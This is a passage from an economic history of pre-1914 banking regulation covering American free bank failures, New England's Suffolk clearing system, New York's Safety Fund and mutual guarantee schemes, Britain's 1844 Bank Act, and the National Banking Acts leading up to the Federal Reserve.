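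Minnesota fits this explanation well. In 1858 the state allowed banks to back notes with bonds it had issued to help railroads. The bonds became almost worthless in the market after a dispute over their security and newspaper threats that the state would not honor them. The state official who was supposed to protect noteholders could have valued the bonds lower, but he was reluctant to because it might look like the state was disowning its own debt. He went on accepting them at 95 percent of face value, and most of the state's free banks failed.

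Michigan passed a second free banking law in 1857 with much stricter rules on acceptable security, and Rockoff found no wildcat banking under it. He took this as evidence that the original law, more than frontier conditions, had caused the earlier wildcat banking. Massachusetts made its 1851 law too strict, requiring such expensive bonds that nobody opened a bank under it until 1859.

Later researchers found that fewer states made the mistake Rockoff described. According to Dwyer, officials valued bonds at the lower of face value and market price everywhere except in New York from 1838 to 1840. Minnesota seems to be another exception in practice, and Rockoff cites a claim that Indiana's auditor may have used face value too. New York's record gives Rockoff's account some support, since 15 of the state's 34 failures came before October 1841. Still, the valuation rule cannot explain the 1861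 losses in Illinois and Wisconsin, which were much larger than Minnesota's.

### Looking for wildcats in Illinois

Economopoulos tested the fraud explanation on the Illinois banks that failed in 1861. He checked whether each had lasted less than a year, whether it had opened when the state would issue notes worth more than the bonds backing them, and whether it was in a place with fewer than 200 people. Fifty-two banks had none of these characteristics, 28 had one, eight had two, and one had all three.

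Illinois valued a bond at its average price over the previous six months, so a sudden fall in prices let a bank receive more notes than its bonds were worth. In April 1861 a founder could have received notes worth 45 percent more than the bonds cost, but none of the failed banks opened then. The timing is not decisive evidence, however, because the Civil War had just begun and few people would have accepted new Illinois notes at par.

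*An Examination of Illinois Free Banks* (Economopoulos 2022), a later study, looked at who owned the banks. The state legislature had blamed "irresponsible and non-resident persons," and some owners fit that description. Chicago residents who owned banks elsewhere in the state used them mainly to issue notes. None of these banks' balance sheets showed ordinary loans to customers, and 41 percent showed no coin. One reason for the lack of loans was that the law capped the interest free banks could charge, while private bankers in Chicago could lend the same notes at higher rates.

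These banks did little for their towns, but Economopoulos did not find that their owners were responsible for the losses. Banks owned by Chicago's private bankers generally closed without loss to noteholders. Losses at the other banks depended on which bonds they held.

### When bond prices fell

Rolnick and Weber (1982), in *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures*, blamed the failures on the banks' bonds. They argued that free banks took a risk unrelated to fraud by financing long-term bonds with notes payable on demand.

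A bond that pays $6 a year forever sells for $100 when investors want a 6 percent return, but for only $75 when they want 8 percent. If the required return rose that much, a bank with $50,000 of these bonds behind $50,000 of notes would have only $37,500 in security. The owner would have to add $12,500 of bonds or withdraw notes. Noteholders would rush to redeem, because those who present their notes early get a full dollar for each and those who wait may get 75 cents. An owner with little else at stake may let the bank fail.

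The dates of the failures fit this explanation. Economopoulos reports that Rolnick and Weber could date 96 of their 104 failures, and that 76 of those occurred while asset prices were falling. Only 11 were consistent with wildcat banking alone. In Illinois all the failures came during steep falls in bond prices, but the size of the fall mattered. Tennessee bonds lost 13 percent in 1854 and 24 percent in 1857, and only two banks failed during those declines combined. The bonds lost 55 percent between June 1860 and June 1861.

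The rules gave Illinois banks a reason to hold southern bonds. Until 1857, $100 of Illinois bonds supported only $80 in notes, while $100 of another state's bonds supported the full $100. By February of that year, Missouri bonds backed more than two-thirds of the notes in Illinois. The commissioners warned of the danger, and the legislature changed the rule so that $100 of any state's bonds supported $90 in notes. The change did not apply to banks that had already deposited their bonds.

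Dwyer suggests that the rule officials adopted to fix Rockoff's problem may also have led banks to buy riskier bonds. Under that rule, a bond with a face value of $100 supported only $100 in notes if it sold for $110, and $95 if it sold for $95. Banks therefore had a reason to avoid the safest bonds, which tended to sell above face value.

In November 1860 the Illinois commissioners ordered 22 banks to deposit more bonds, a quarter by February 20 and the rest by March 20. Bond prices kept falling, and in 1861 the commissioners demanded more bonds from all but 17 of the state's banks. They delayed selling failed banks' bonds for fear of driving prices down further, and let noteholders exchange their notes for the bonds. Economopoulos could not tell whether these demands or the noteholders' own protests closed the banks. If the demands did, an official safeguard helped turn a fall in bond prices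 into widespread bank closures.

Falling bond prices don't explain every episode of trouble at free banks. In 1854, Ohio's ban on small out-of-state notes sent Indiana notes back to Indiana for redemption. Dwyer found that the price of Indiana bonds, which made up about two-thirds of the banks' security, dropped about 10 percent only after the public had begun to turn away from the notes. The loss of demand for the notes probably caused the fall in bond prices.

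### Free banks and chartered banks compared

Jaremski (2010), in *Free Bank Failures*, tested the explanations on a much larger sample, the annual balance sheets of almost every American bank before the Civil War. He used them to estimate each bank's chance of failing from one year to the next. Almost 30 percent of the 872 free banks failed. He concluded that the requirement to secure notes with bonds was the underlying problem.

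Unlike free banks, chartered banks generally had no legal duty to back their notes with bonds. According to a passage from Jaremski's dissertation that the Cato Institute quotes, falling bond prices were associated with failures among free banks but not among chartered banks, and only the prices of the bonds that free banks had to buy made a difference.

The Cato article concludes that American free banks failed because they were over-regulated. Jaremski's results are good evidence that the bond rule created a common weakness, the fifth danger listed earlier. They are weaker evidence that open entry would have been safe without the rule, because chartered banks also had a legislature's approval, and some could open branches. And when a bank that had made few loans except to its owner failed, the bonds were the main asset left to repay noteholders.

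A 2013 Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper describes the bond rules as an implicit state guarantee that notes would keep their value. That guarantee was believable only while investors trusted the states' debts, and in 1861 they no longer trusted the debts of several states.

### Whether trouble spread from bank to bank

Rolnick and Weber concluded in their later study that free bank failures were not contagious. They argued that the free banking laws gave the public enough information to tell a weak bank from a sound one. The banks published their reports, and the bonds traded on the New York Stock Exchange, so a careful noteholder could see which banks were in trouble.

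Note prices suggest that people were less discerning in a panic. By December 1854, the notes of nearly 90 percent of Indiana's free banks were selling in New York at discounts of 25 percent or more. Yet among the Indiana banks known to have failed in 1854 and 1855, noteholders lost an average of 12 percent, and the worst loss was 20 percent. Some of the discount reflected the expected wait for payment, but the notes of banks that later paid in full were discounted too. In June 1861, every Illinois bank's notes sold at a discount of at least 60 percent, but the average loss turned out to be about 22 percent.

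Whether these panics count as contagion depends on the definition. Rolnick and Weber meant trouble that spreads to banks the original shock did not touch, and neither panic clearly shows sound banks failing because of their neighbors. Ohio's ban reduced demand for the notes of all Indiana's banks at once, and the fall in southern bonds in 1861 directly hit most of the banks in Illinois and Wisconsin. Of the 27 free banks that closed in Indiana between July 1854 and January 1856, seven paid in full, ten failed, and the records don't show what happened to the other ten.

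The panic of 1837 reveals little about free banks because it came only months after Michigan passed the first free banking law. Nearly all the banks involved had charters, so it does show that legislative approval did not prevent panics. In the panic of 1857, discounts on bank notes in Philadelphia jumped as banks suspended payment in coin, then fell within a year, according to Rockoff's figures. People holding free bank notes lost very little in the end. New York's notes kept their full expected value, Wisconsin had no failures until 1860, and Illinois had only the two already mentioned. Banks across the country had trouble paying at the same time, but free banks mostly recovered.

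As notes came back and banks closed, note circulation fell by 45 percent in Indiana between October 1854 and January 1856. Between January 1860 and January 1862, it fell by 60 percent in Wisconsin and 84 percent in Illinois. These declines left whole communities short of the money they used for wages and trade, including people who had never dealt with a failed bank. By the definition used here, Illinois suffered a systemic failure in 1861 even if trouble did not spread from one bank to another.

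Wisconsin's banks held up better than Illinois's partly because they jointly stopped paying coin, and the legislature suspended the rule that would have closed them for it. Dwyer and Iftekhar Hasan compared the two states in *Suspension of payments, bank failures, and the nonbank public's losses* (1996) and described the episode as close to a controlled experiment. About 44 percent of Wisconsin's banks closed, against 81 percent in Illinois. Dwyer estimates that the joint suspension reduced noteholders' losses by about 20 percentage points.

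## What banks achieved by regulating one another

Wisconsin's banks came through 1861 better than Illinois's partly because they acted together, but they improvised the arrangement after the trouble had begun. Banks elsewhere had been organizing for decades. New England's banks cleared their notes through a single bank in Boston, and several states made banks insure or guarantee each other's debts. These schemes fell between pure competition and central control, as did the market in bank notes, where dealers priced the notes of almost every bank in the country.

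### What the price of a note revealed

Specialist note brokers set the discounts on notes from distant banks. In Philadelphia, Baltimore and Cincinnati, they bought these notes below face value and sent agents to redeem them. *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes* (Bodenhorn 2023) explains that larger cities often had as many as a dozen competing brokers, and that prominent ones published the banknote reporters, which listed the discounts. If a Philadelphia reporter printed "¾" beside a Baltimore bank, that bank's dollar note was worth 99¼ cents in specie. A merchant offered an unfamiliar note could look up the bank, check the note against descriptions of counterfeits, and accept it at the broker's price.

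The economist Gary Gorton analyzed these quotations as if they were bond prices, treating a note ten days' travel from its bank like a bond due in ten days. In his model, a note's price falls as the journey gets longer, as the bank borrows more relative to its capital, and as its assets get riskier. *The Enforceability of Private Money Contracts, Market Efficiency, and Technological Change* uses monthly note prices he gathered for banks across North America from 1838 to 1859, together with the time and cost of travel.

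Gorton then looked at new banks in *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* (1996). Their notes sold at larger discounts than those of otherwise similar banks with a track record, and the extra discount shrank as the new banks showed that they could redeem their notes. The extra discount also gave brokers a reason to test new banks by returning their notes for redemption. If brokers pay $990 for $1,000 of an established bank's notes and $970 for $1,000 of a new bank's, and the trip to either bank costs $10, they earn nothing by returning the first bundle and $20 by returning the second. A new bank's notes therefore came back sooner, which made it harder to issue a large quantity of notes and disappear. Gorton thinks this explains why wildcat banking did not become pervasive.

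Other evidence suggests that buyers could tell safer banks from riskier ones. Jaremski's *Bank-Specific Default Risk in the Pricing of Bank Note Discounts* (2011) uses prices from New York City and Philadelphia and finds that discounts responded almost entirely to things that made a bank more likely to default, such as suspended payments and falling bond prices. Rolnick and Weber's *Explaining the Demand for Free Bank Notes* (1988) reports that well-backed notes traded at or near par, while Minnesota notes backed by poor bonds traded well below it.

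Many of these prices, however, may not have been ones at which anyone traded. Bodenhorn used bank reports and a small broker's journals to trace where notes went, and found that most stayed within about 50 miles of the issuer. In March 1842 Philadelphia's Bank of Pennsylvania held $233,587 of other banks' notes, and the only one from the West was a $10 note from Tennessee. Dealers must therefore have quoted prices for many notes they rarely saw. These quotes were probably informed estimates, since the prices in different reporters usually had a correlation above 0.90.

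People near a bank held most of its notes. They normally accepted the notes at par, so they saw no discount that would have signaled a risk. Merchants could protect themselves more simply by accepting only the notes that their own banks would take. The Cato Institute argues that ordinary people could have done the same. Workers had less choice if their employers paid wages in doubtful notes, as some in Wisconsin did in 1861.

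### One bank clears New England's notes

In 1803 Boston's banks agreed to refuse the notes of country banks, hoping their own notes would circulate more widely. Rolnick, Smith and Weber (1998) describe in *Lessons From a Laissez-Faire Payments System* how this plan backfired. Brokers began buying the country notes at a discount, and the notes kept circulating in Boston. Competition among buyers cut the discount from 3 percent to 1 percent by 1818 and to half a percent soon after the Suffolk Bank entered the business in 1819.

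In 1824 the Suffolk was still trying to get rid of country notes, and it joined six other Boston banks in raising $300,000 to buy them up and return them to their issuers for coin. A year later the partners decided they could earn more by clearing the notes than by driving them out. Rolnick, Smith and Weber (1997) describe the terms in *The United States' Experience with State Bank Notes*. To join, a country bank left an interest-free deposit of $2,000 with the Suffolk for every $100,000 of its capital, plus a further sum to cover its notes as they came in. It could then deposit other New England banks' notes at full value. The Suffolk sorted the notes each day and posted the net amount to each bank's account the next day. It returned nonmembers' notes for coin as fast as it could.

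This made issuing too many notes expensive. A bank whose notes outran its deposits had to borrow from the Suffolk at 2 percent a month. A $10,000 shortfall would cost it $200 a month, while $10,000 of loans at 6 percent a year would earn it only $50 a month. If the debt grew too large and lasted too long, the Suffolk returned the bank's notes to it for payment. The Ayr Bank had been able to keep its Scottish rivals waiting for funds from London. A New England bank faced a single creditor that saw its account every day and would bear the loss if the bank failed owing it money.

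By 1836 the Suffolk system had close to 300 members, nearly all the banks in New England. It handled about $2 million of notes a month at the end of 1825 and close to $30 million a month in 1858. Its members' notes were accepted at face value throughout the region, which no other American region achieved for long. Calomiris and Kahn (1996) found in *The Efficiency of Self-Regulated Payments Systems* that country banks could also issue more notes and keep less coin.

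The Suffolk Bank cleared weak banks' notes at the same price as strong banks' notes, so a note that passed at par was not necessarily safe. Rolnick and colleagues estimate that a Massachusetts note picked at random in 1835, when the Suffolk system was near full membership, would eventually have paid 94 cents on the dollar on average. From 1840 on, the figure was always above 99 cents. The estimate counts every bank that failed before 1861, so someone who spent the note within a few weeks ran much less risk.

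Karen Palasek's dissertation, *Institutional Constraints in New York and New England* (1988), argues that market discipline in New England worked better than New York's detailed free banking law. However, notes from the two regions look about equally safe after the early 1840s. New York's free bank notes kept nearly all their expected value, and so did Massachusetts notes, which were worth at least 99.8 cents on the dollar at every date Rolnick and colleagues checked between 1845 and 1857. New York's notes also came to circulate close to par under state law. From 1842 the state required country banks to appoint an agent in Albany or New York City to redeem their notes at a small discount, and by the early 1850s most of those notes sold in New York City for 99.625 or 99.75 cents on the dollar.

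The Suffolk's usefulness in a panic is harder to judge. Boston's banks stopped paying coin on May 12, 1837, two days after New York's. In *The Suffolk Bank and the Panic of 1837*, Rolnick, Smith and Weber (2000) found from the Suffolk's balance sheets that it kept lending to other banks and clearing about as many notes as before. Other large banks did not lend in this way. The Massachusetts economy then did better than Pennsylvania's, which fits the Suffolk having acted as a lender of last resort, though Rolnick and colleagues say other explanations are possible. New York had no Suffolk Bank, yet its banks also resumed paying coin by the end of May 1838, months before most of the country.

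### New York's Safety Fund

In 1829 New York's legislature adopted an insurance plan by Joshua Forman, a Syracuse businessman who had read about the Hong merchants of Canton. These merchants held special charters to trade with foreigners and were liable for one another's debts. New York's chartered banks also shared a privilege, issuing the state's paper money, and Forman thought they should "in common be answerable for that paper." The FDIC (2024), the federal agency that insures American bank deposits, includes the scheme in its own history.

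Every bank that received or renewed a charter paid half a percent of its capital into the fund each year until it had contributed 3 percent. If a bank failed, the fund paid its noteholders and depositors whatever they had not recovered from the sale of the bank's assets.

The charge depended only on a bank's capital, so a bank with $100,000 of capital paid $500 a year whether it lent carefully or recklessly. The fund was also small. If all 90 original members had been that size, the full fund would have held $270,000, and the banks could have added at most $45,000 a year to refill it. Three failures that each left $100,000 unpaid would have emptied it.

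Legislators saw that insurance could make people careless. One of them, a Mr. Hubbell, warned that the insurance fund would relax the "public scrutiny and watchfulness" that kept bankers honest. The state therefore limited a bank's notes to twice its capital and its loans to two and a half times its capital. It also appointed three commissioners, who examined each bank three times a year. But they could only ask a court to act if a bank was insolvent or had broken the law, so they could not close one just for lending badly.

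The fund worked at first. When several banks were in danger of failing in 1837, the state comptroller used the fund to redeem their notes, and the banks survived and repaid the money. The fund could not cover the failures that followed. Clement (2010), in *An Antebellum Lesson*, cites research by Warren Weber showing that four banks failed in 1841 with claims of more than $1.7 million, when the fund had $572,000. Three more failed in 1842 with claims of $532,000, when the fund had $497,000.

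To pay the claims, New York sold nearly $1 million of state bonds, which the surviving banks repaid through later contributions. Every creditor had received full payment by the end of 1847. Noteholders who could not wait often had to sell their notes at 30 to 50 percent below face value. In 1842 the legislature stopped insuring deposits and covered only notes.

Vermont and Michigan copied the fund with worse results. Creditors of a Vermont bank that failed in 1839 waited 12 years for their money, and creditors of another that failed in 1857 recovered less than half of what they claimed from the fund. Michigan's fund had to cover free banks as well as chartered ones. Banks began failing before the fund had built up any money, and it ended $1.2 million short.

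### Banks that answered for each other's debts

Under Indiana's scheme of 1834, the State Bank of Indiana was a group of independent banks, eventually 13, which the law called branches. Each had its own stockholders, issued its own notes and kept its own profits. The scheme had no fund, but each branch was liable for the debts of all the others. The bank's board had one director from each branch and several members chosen by the legislature. It examined every branch twice a year and received monthly accounts. It could limit a branch's lending and dividends or close it for mismanagement, and the branch could not appeal.

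In a group this small, each bank had good reason to watch the rest. If a member failed and left $120,000 unpaid, each of 12 survivors would owe $10,000. With 89 survivors, as in New York's original fund, each would owe about $1,350, and New York's annual limit would have spread that over several years. A banker might go to some trouble to avoid paying $10,000, and an Indiana banker had a colleague on the board who could intervene.

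No branch failed in the scheme's 30 years, whereas the same state's free banks, which opened under the law of 1852, had trouble within two years. Besides good supervision, the branches benefited from facing little competition in issuing notes before 1852, because a bank with protected profits has more to lose by gambling.

Ohio set up a similar scheme in 1845, with about 34 branches, and Iowa followed in 1858. Both schemes guaranteed only notes. Each branch also kept a reserve with the board, equal to 10 percent of its notes in Ohio and 12.5 percent in Iowa. If a branch failed, the sound ones paid its noteholders at once, a protection New York's noteholders had waited years for. The sound branches then recovered the money from the reserve, which the board refilled by selling the failed branch's assets.

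Four Ohio branches failed, one in 1852 after an embezzlement and three in 1854 because their assets had lost value. The other branches redeemed all of the failed branches' notes in full. The Ohio board sometimes collected money from healthy branches to keep weak ones open. Its president defended the practice in 1855, saying that a branch's failure "would have, in all probability, carried several others with it." None of Iowa's branches failed, but the scheme lasted only seven years, and the FDIC points out that it operated in better economic conditions.

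Mutual guarantees did not stop panics. A guarantee from other banks reassures people less when they fear that those banks are in trouble too. Indiana's branches suspended payment in May 1837, along with almost all other banks. Ohio's branches kept paying in 1857, but Weber thinks this may be because the state's banking authorities also took measures that made it harder to present notes for redemption.

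### Loan certificates

City clearing houses later found a way to pool reserves in such a panic. The New York Clearing House opened in 1853 as a place for the city's banks to exchange checks and settle the difference. It inspected its members and could expel them. In 1860 it first issued loan certificates, which members used in place of coin to settle with each other.

Suppose a member owes the other members $60,000 in coin during a panic and has $100,000 of sound loans that it cannot sell. It hands the loans to a committee of bankers, which judges their quality and issues certificates for three-quarters of their value, or $75,000. The bank pays interest on the certificates. It uses $60,000 of them to settle its debt and saves its coin for its customers. The other members have to accept the certificates. If the bank fails and the loans don't cover the certificates, all the members share the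 loss.

The clearing house acted as a lender of last resort run by the banks themselves. This needed bankers who could value one another's loans quickly and who had reason to be strict, since they would pay for any mistake. Members normally published their accounts every week, but in a panic the clearing house published only the combined totals so that depositors could not pick out the weakest bank. This protected sound banks from rumor, but it also protected weak ones.

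Certificates freed the coin that members would otherwise have paid each other, but they did not add to the supply. When people everywhere wanted cash, as in 1873, 1893 and 1907, New York's banks still had to restrict withdrawals.

### Few members, shared losses and the power to close

| Scheme | Members | Who paid when a member failed | Who could stop a reckless member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
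| New York Safety Fund | 90 at the start | A fund limited to 3 percent of members' capital | A court, if the bank was insolvent or had broken the law | Fund overwhelmed in 1841; state borrowed to pay creditors |
| Indiana | 13 | All other members, for all debts | A board of members and state appointees | No failures |
| Ohio | About 34 | All other members, for notes | A board of members | Four failures; noteholders paid in full |
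| Suffolk system | Nearly 300 | Nobody, though the Suffolk risked what it had lent | The Suffolk, by refusing credit and returning notes | Notes at par for more than 30 years |

Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, attributes the differences to whether members had both a strong incentive to control each other's risks and the power to do so. New York's insured banks had little of either. Ohio's banks had less at stake than Indiana's because they guaranteed only notes, not deposits. Charles Calomiris similarly argues in *Deposit insurance* (1989) that the successful schemes covered nearly all the banks but were small enough for members to watch each other closely.

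The Suffolk system worked with hundreds of members because one bank supervised them all and had its own money at risk. Having few members seems to matter mainly when banks share supervision, since each can then leave it to the others.

Three mutual guarantees are very few cases, and two of them were too brief or too limited in reach to prove much. Weber also found that, across all the insurance schemes, members failed somewhat more often than other banks. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) reviewed bank insurance around the world in *Deposit Insurance* and concluded that it has generally made banking systems riskier, and that the rare exceptions had rules that kept members from taking advantage of the insurance.

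The strongest evidence against mutual guarantees is in Goodspeed's *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability* (2017), which compares banks in neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where the economies were similar but the banking laws differed. The longer a county had been under mutual insurance, the more likely its banks were to fail. This effect appeared in ordinary years for schemes that covered all debts and in crisis years for schemes that covered only notes. Deposits, notes and lending also shrank more in counties with longer exposure to mutual insurance during the panic of 1857. Long exposure to double liability had the opposite effect.

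Goodspeed's finding is hard to reconcile with Indiana's record. Indiana had the only mutual guarantee of all debts, and no member bank failed, so the failures behind that part of his result may have been at other banks in the same counties. If so, the scheme may have protected its members without helping neighboring banks, or may even have hurt those banks by drawing away their safer customers. The fall in lending in 1857 is a more direct challenge, because it suggests that a guarantee can keep banks open without sustaining lending.

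### Clubs and cartels

Bankers who can inspect and expel a rival can also use those powers to limit competition. The Boston banks tried to drive out country notes in 1803 and again in 1824, so the Suffolk system grew out of a plan to suppress competitors. Country banks that stayed out of the system could expect the Suffolk to present their notes for coin as quickly as possible.

The Suffolk also made a lot of money from the arrangement. In 1850 it paid a half-yearly dividend of 5 percent, while other Boston banks and the Massachusetts country banks averaged about 4 percent. Critics tried to set up a rival clearing bank in the 1830s but could not get a charter. Massachusetts chartered the Bank of Mutual Redemption in 1855, and New England banks were to own at least half of its stock. It opened in 1858 and paid interest on members' redemption deposits, which the Suffolk had never done. By 1860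 the Suffolk had left the clearing business.

Rolnick and colleagues take this as evidence that the Suffolk was a monopoly with government protection. Vermont had given the Suffolk's members a tax advantage in 1842, and an 1843 Massachusetts law also pushed banks toward joining by forbidding them to pay out other banks' notes. Rolnick and colleagues add that clearing may be a natural monopoly, a business in which one large firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. If so, a second clearing bank would replace the first, and the two would not compete for long.

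Calomiris and Kahn reply that Boston's banks did not have unusually high profits or share prices, so there is no sign that they exploited their control of payments. This is compatible with the figures from Rolnick and colleagues, who also found ordinary profits at the other Boston banks. If the system was a cartel, nearly all the gains went to one member. For more than 30 years, the country banks evidently thought the service was worth its price, although they had no comparable alternative.

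Exclusion can do more damage than high charges. On March 16, 1842, Philadelphia's banks jointly refused the notes of the Bank of Penn Township, just outside the city. Its customers ran on it and it stopped paying. The next day the run spread across the city, and every bank there had to suspend coin payments. The run died down after the directors met and promised to accept the notes of banks that were still paying coin. The refusal frightened the customers of all the other banks, even though refusing a weak bank's notes is how rivals are supposed to discipline it.

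A group of banks that regulate one another can also be harmed by firms outside the group, over which it has no power. The New York panic of 1907 centered on trust companies, which did much the same business as banks but mostly did not belong to the clearing house. They had no right to its certificates and had not been subject to its inspections.

Defenders of private regulation can fairly answer that a club has to exclude some banks, because otherwise its members would be guaranteeing the debts of banks they could not control. That is roughly what went wrong in New York. A government supervisor can check whether an expulsion is justified. FINRA, which polices American securities brokers under a federal agency and which some people want to copy for AI, works this way. Competition between clubs can also be a strong safeguard. It quickly defeated the Suffolk, but the Suffolk's rival needed a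 charter, which the legislature took about 20 years to grant.

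## What changed when note issue was centralized

Edinburgh's note exchange was still running when Parliament stopped new banks from issuing notes, and hundreds of American free banks were open when Congress began to replace them. Both governments changed the rules for a whole banking system at once, so historians can compare the same country before and after, which avoids some of the problems of comparing Scotland with England. But wars and new kinds of banking arrived in the same years, making the effects of the laws harder to isolate.

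### Britain after 1844

Sir Robert Peel's government acted on the theory of the Currency School. These economists blamed England's crises of 1825 and 1837 on banks that could print notes as they liked, and they wanted the supply of paper money to rise and fall exactly as gold coin would have. The Free Banking School answered that Scotland had suffered less with fewer rules. Kurt Schuler reports in his chapter of Dowd's collection that two Bank of England officials drafted the act of 1844.

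The act let the Bank of England back £14 million of its notes with securities and required it to hold gold, or a limited amount of silver, for every pound of notes above that. With about £21 million of notes in circulation, the Bank needed about £7 million of metal. If holders redeemed £2 million of notes to send gold abroad, the Bank would have £5 million of metal left and could have no more than £19 million of notes outstanding, so it could not replace the redeemed notes by making new loans. The other English and Welsh issuers had to stay within a combined £8.5 million, roughly what they already had in circulation, and the Bank could take over part of the allowance of any that stopped issuing. The Scottish act of 1845 worked in much the same way, with an allowance for each bank.

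The rule made it hard to issue too many notes, but it also restricted the Bank in a panic, when merchants and bankers wanted to hold more notes. The government had to lift the limit, the central rule of the 1844 act, in 1847, 1857 and 1866. In 1847 and 1866 the permission alone calmed the market, and the Bank exceeded the limit only in 1857. That calming effect fits Diamond and Dybvig's model, in which people stop running on a bank once they are sure of being paid.

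Schuler thinks the Currency School was wrong to ignore deposits, which are as much a part of the money supply as notes. By Cameron's figures, in Duncan and Nolan, the notes of Scottish banks grew from £3.4 million to £5.0 million between 1845 and 1865, while their deposits, which the act left out, grew from £33 million to £57 million.

A limit on notes also did not stop bad lending, which brought down two large Glasgow banks. The Western Bank, which had more branches than any other bank in Scotland, failed in November 1857. The City of Glasgow Bank failed in October 1878 after years of false accounts, and its directors went to prison. Depositors and noteholders got their money back because the shareholders had unlimited liability, and the City of Glasgow Bank's failure ruined most of its shareholders.

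Scotland had one large bank failure in the 129 years before the act and two in the 33 years after it. That is too few to show that the act caused the increase, particularly since banks held far more deposits by then. But the act had closed note issue to newcomers, and the number of issuing banks fell from 19 in 1845 to 12 in 1865. Having a central issuer in England did not make the remaining banks lend more carefully.

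### How the Bank of England became a lender of last resort

In May 1866 Overend, Gurney and Company, a London firm that dealt in commercial bills, failed and set off a panic. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, criticized the Bank of England's conduct and argued in *Lombard Street* (1873) that in a panic it should lend freely, at a high rate of interest, to anyone with good security. The high rate discourages firms that could borrow elsewhere, and the security requirement keeps out firms that are already insolvent.

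The Bank learned to do this without choosing which firms to save. *Could the United States Have had a Better Central Bank?* (Bordo 2011) quotes the historian Forrest Capie, who imagined a discount window of frosted glass raised a few inches. People push their bills through the gap and receive cash if the bills are good, and the central banker neither knows nor cares who they are. According to Schuler, some of the Bank's directors resisted the role until 1890, when the Bank rescued Barings.

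Bagehot himself would have preferred many banks of about equal size, each keeping its own reserves. But he thought that proposing to change the Bank's constitution was as useless as proposing to replace the English monarchy with a republic. In *The Fed at 100*, a debate held for the centenary of the Federal Reserve, O'Driscoll goes further and argues that concentrating the country's reserves in one bank caused the panics.

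Countries could evidently avoid banking crises with or without a central issuer, so comparing them supports neither side fully. *Has the Fed been a failure?* (Selgin, Lastrapes and White, 2012) reports that among six Western countries Bordo surveyed in 1986, only the United States had banking crises. Britain, France and Germany had central banks, Canada had none for most of its history, and Sweden long had private issuers competing with a state bank. The United States differed from the others in having thousands of small banks with one office each.

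### The national banks

Congress passed the first of the National Banking Acts in February 1863 with little debate. Champ gives two main reasons for the acts, creating a uniform currency and raising money for the Union's war effort. One rule served both purposes by requiring a bank to buy federal bonds before it could issue notes, which could be worth up to 90 percent of the bonds' value.

State banks kept issuing their own notes until Congress imposed the 10 percent tax. A state bank that lent out $1,000 of its own notes at 6 percent would earn $60 in a year and owe $100 in tax. By 1870 the country had 1,638 national banks and only 325 state banks, according to the University of Groningen's *National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864*.

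People who used paper money gained a lot. A dollar note from any national bank was worth a dollar anywhere in the country, so shopkeepers no longer had to look up discounts in a banknote reporter. If the bank failed, the Treasury redeemed its notes in full. Congress had kept free banking's rule that bonds must back notes, but it required federal bonds, which were safer. Federal bonds did not collapse as southern bonds had in 1861, partly because the Union won the war.

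### Why the panics continued

The bond rule tied the number of notes to the price of government debt. Suppose a bank can lend at 6 percent. It buys bonds with a face value of $100,000 that pay 4 percent and issues $90,000 of notes. Each year it earns $4,000 from the bonds and $5,400 from lending the notes, and pays a 1 percent tax of $900 on the notes, which leaves $8,500. If the bonds cost $100,000, the bank could have earned $6,000 by lending that money directly, so issuing notes makes it $2,500 better off.

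If the bonds instead cost $125,000, lending that sum directly would have earned $7,500 a year. The bonds would still pay back only $100,000, so if they matured in 20 years, the bank would lose another $1,250 a year. Issuing notes would then leave it $250 a year worse off. As the government paid down its war debt, bonds became more expensive and banks had less reason to issue notes, whether or not people needed more of them.

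People needed more notes every autumn, when farmers paid workers to bring in the harvest. Country banks met the demand by drawing on their balances in the cities, and most of the period's panics came in autumn. Bordo describes how the reserve rules made this worse. A bank in a large city had to hold a reserve equal to 25 percent of its deposits but could keep half of that reserve on deposit in New York, where it earned interest. New York banks lent much of this money to stockbrokers and could demand it back at any time.

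Suppose a bank in a large city has $100,000 of deposits and a $25,000 reserve, half in its own vault and half in a New York bank. If the New York bank keeps a quarter of its $12,500 in cash and lends the rest to brokers, only $15,625 of the reserve is in any vault. When banks across the country withdrew at once, the New York banks had to call in their loans, brokers had to sell shares, and a shortage of notes turned into a stock market crash. A crash could also come first and lead to a run on the banks.

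Historians count the panics differently. Bordo counts four serious ones and several minor ones. Elmus Wicker, whose work Selgin and colleagues follow, counts three major panics (1873, 1893 and 1907) and two that never fully developed (1884 and 1890) because the clearing houses and the Treasury supplied emergency funds in time. In the three major panics, notes were so scarce that a $100 check might buy only $97 in notes.

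Panics harmed people far beyond the banks' own customers. Andrew Jalil, an economic historian whose figures Selgin and colleagues cite, compared recessions between 1866 and 1914. Output fell by an average of 12.3 percent in recessions with a major panic and 4.5 percent in the others, and recovery took 2.7 years after the former and one year after the latter. Some of that difference must exist because deep recessions make panics more likely. Even so, the country had systemic failures despite its licensed, supervised issuers and perfectly safe notes.

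People in these panics wanted to turn deposits into notes, and the new rules on notes did little to make deposits safer. Banks without federal charters could no longer issue notes profitably, but they could still take deposits. FinRegRag's *Why We Have the Bank Regulators We Have* draws on historian Eugene White to show how states competed for banks by lowering capital requirements. There were about 4,000 state banks by the 1880s and 14,000 by the time Congress created the Federal Reserve. The federal government then lowered capital requirements for national banks too.

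Defenders of private issue blame the panics on the rules against branches and the requirement to back notes with bonds. In 1894 the American Bankers' Association, meeting in Baltimore, proposed letting banks issue notes without special collateral, as Canadian banks did. Schuler says small banks that feared competition from branches helped to block it. After the panic of 1907, Congress passed the Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 1908, which let groups of banks issue emergency notes with the Treasury's permission. The act's only real test came in August 1914, when war broke out in Europe before the Federal Reserve had opened. The banks issued the emergency notes, and nobody had to pay a premium for currency. The scheme fixed the shortage of notes without a central issuer, though we can't tell from one episode whether it would have coped with the 1930s.

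### The Federal Reserve and the 1930s

The panic of 1907 persuaded Congress that the country needed a permanent lender of last resort. Paul Warburg, a banker, wanted a central bank on the European model, with 20 branches and a single policy. Senator Nelson Aldrich put much of the plan into a bill after a secret meeting of bankers on Jekyll Island, but the Senate rejected it. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 instead set up 12 regional banks, each setting its own interest rate on loans, and a board in Washington. Meltzer (2014), a historian of the Federal Reserve, stresses that its founders expected the gold standard to continue and gave the new institution little discretion.

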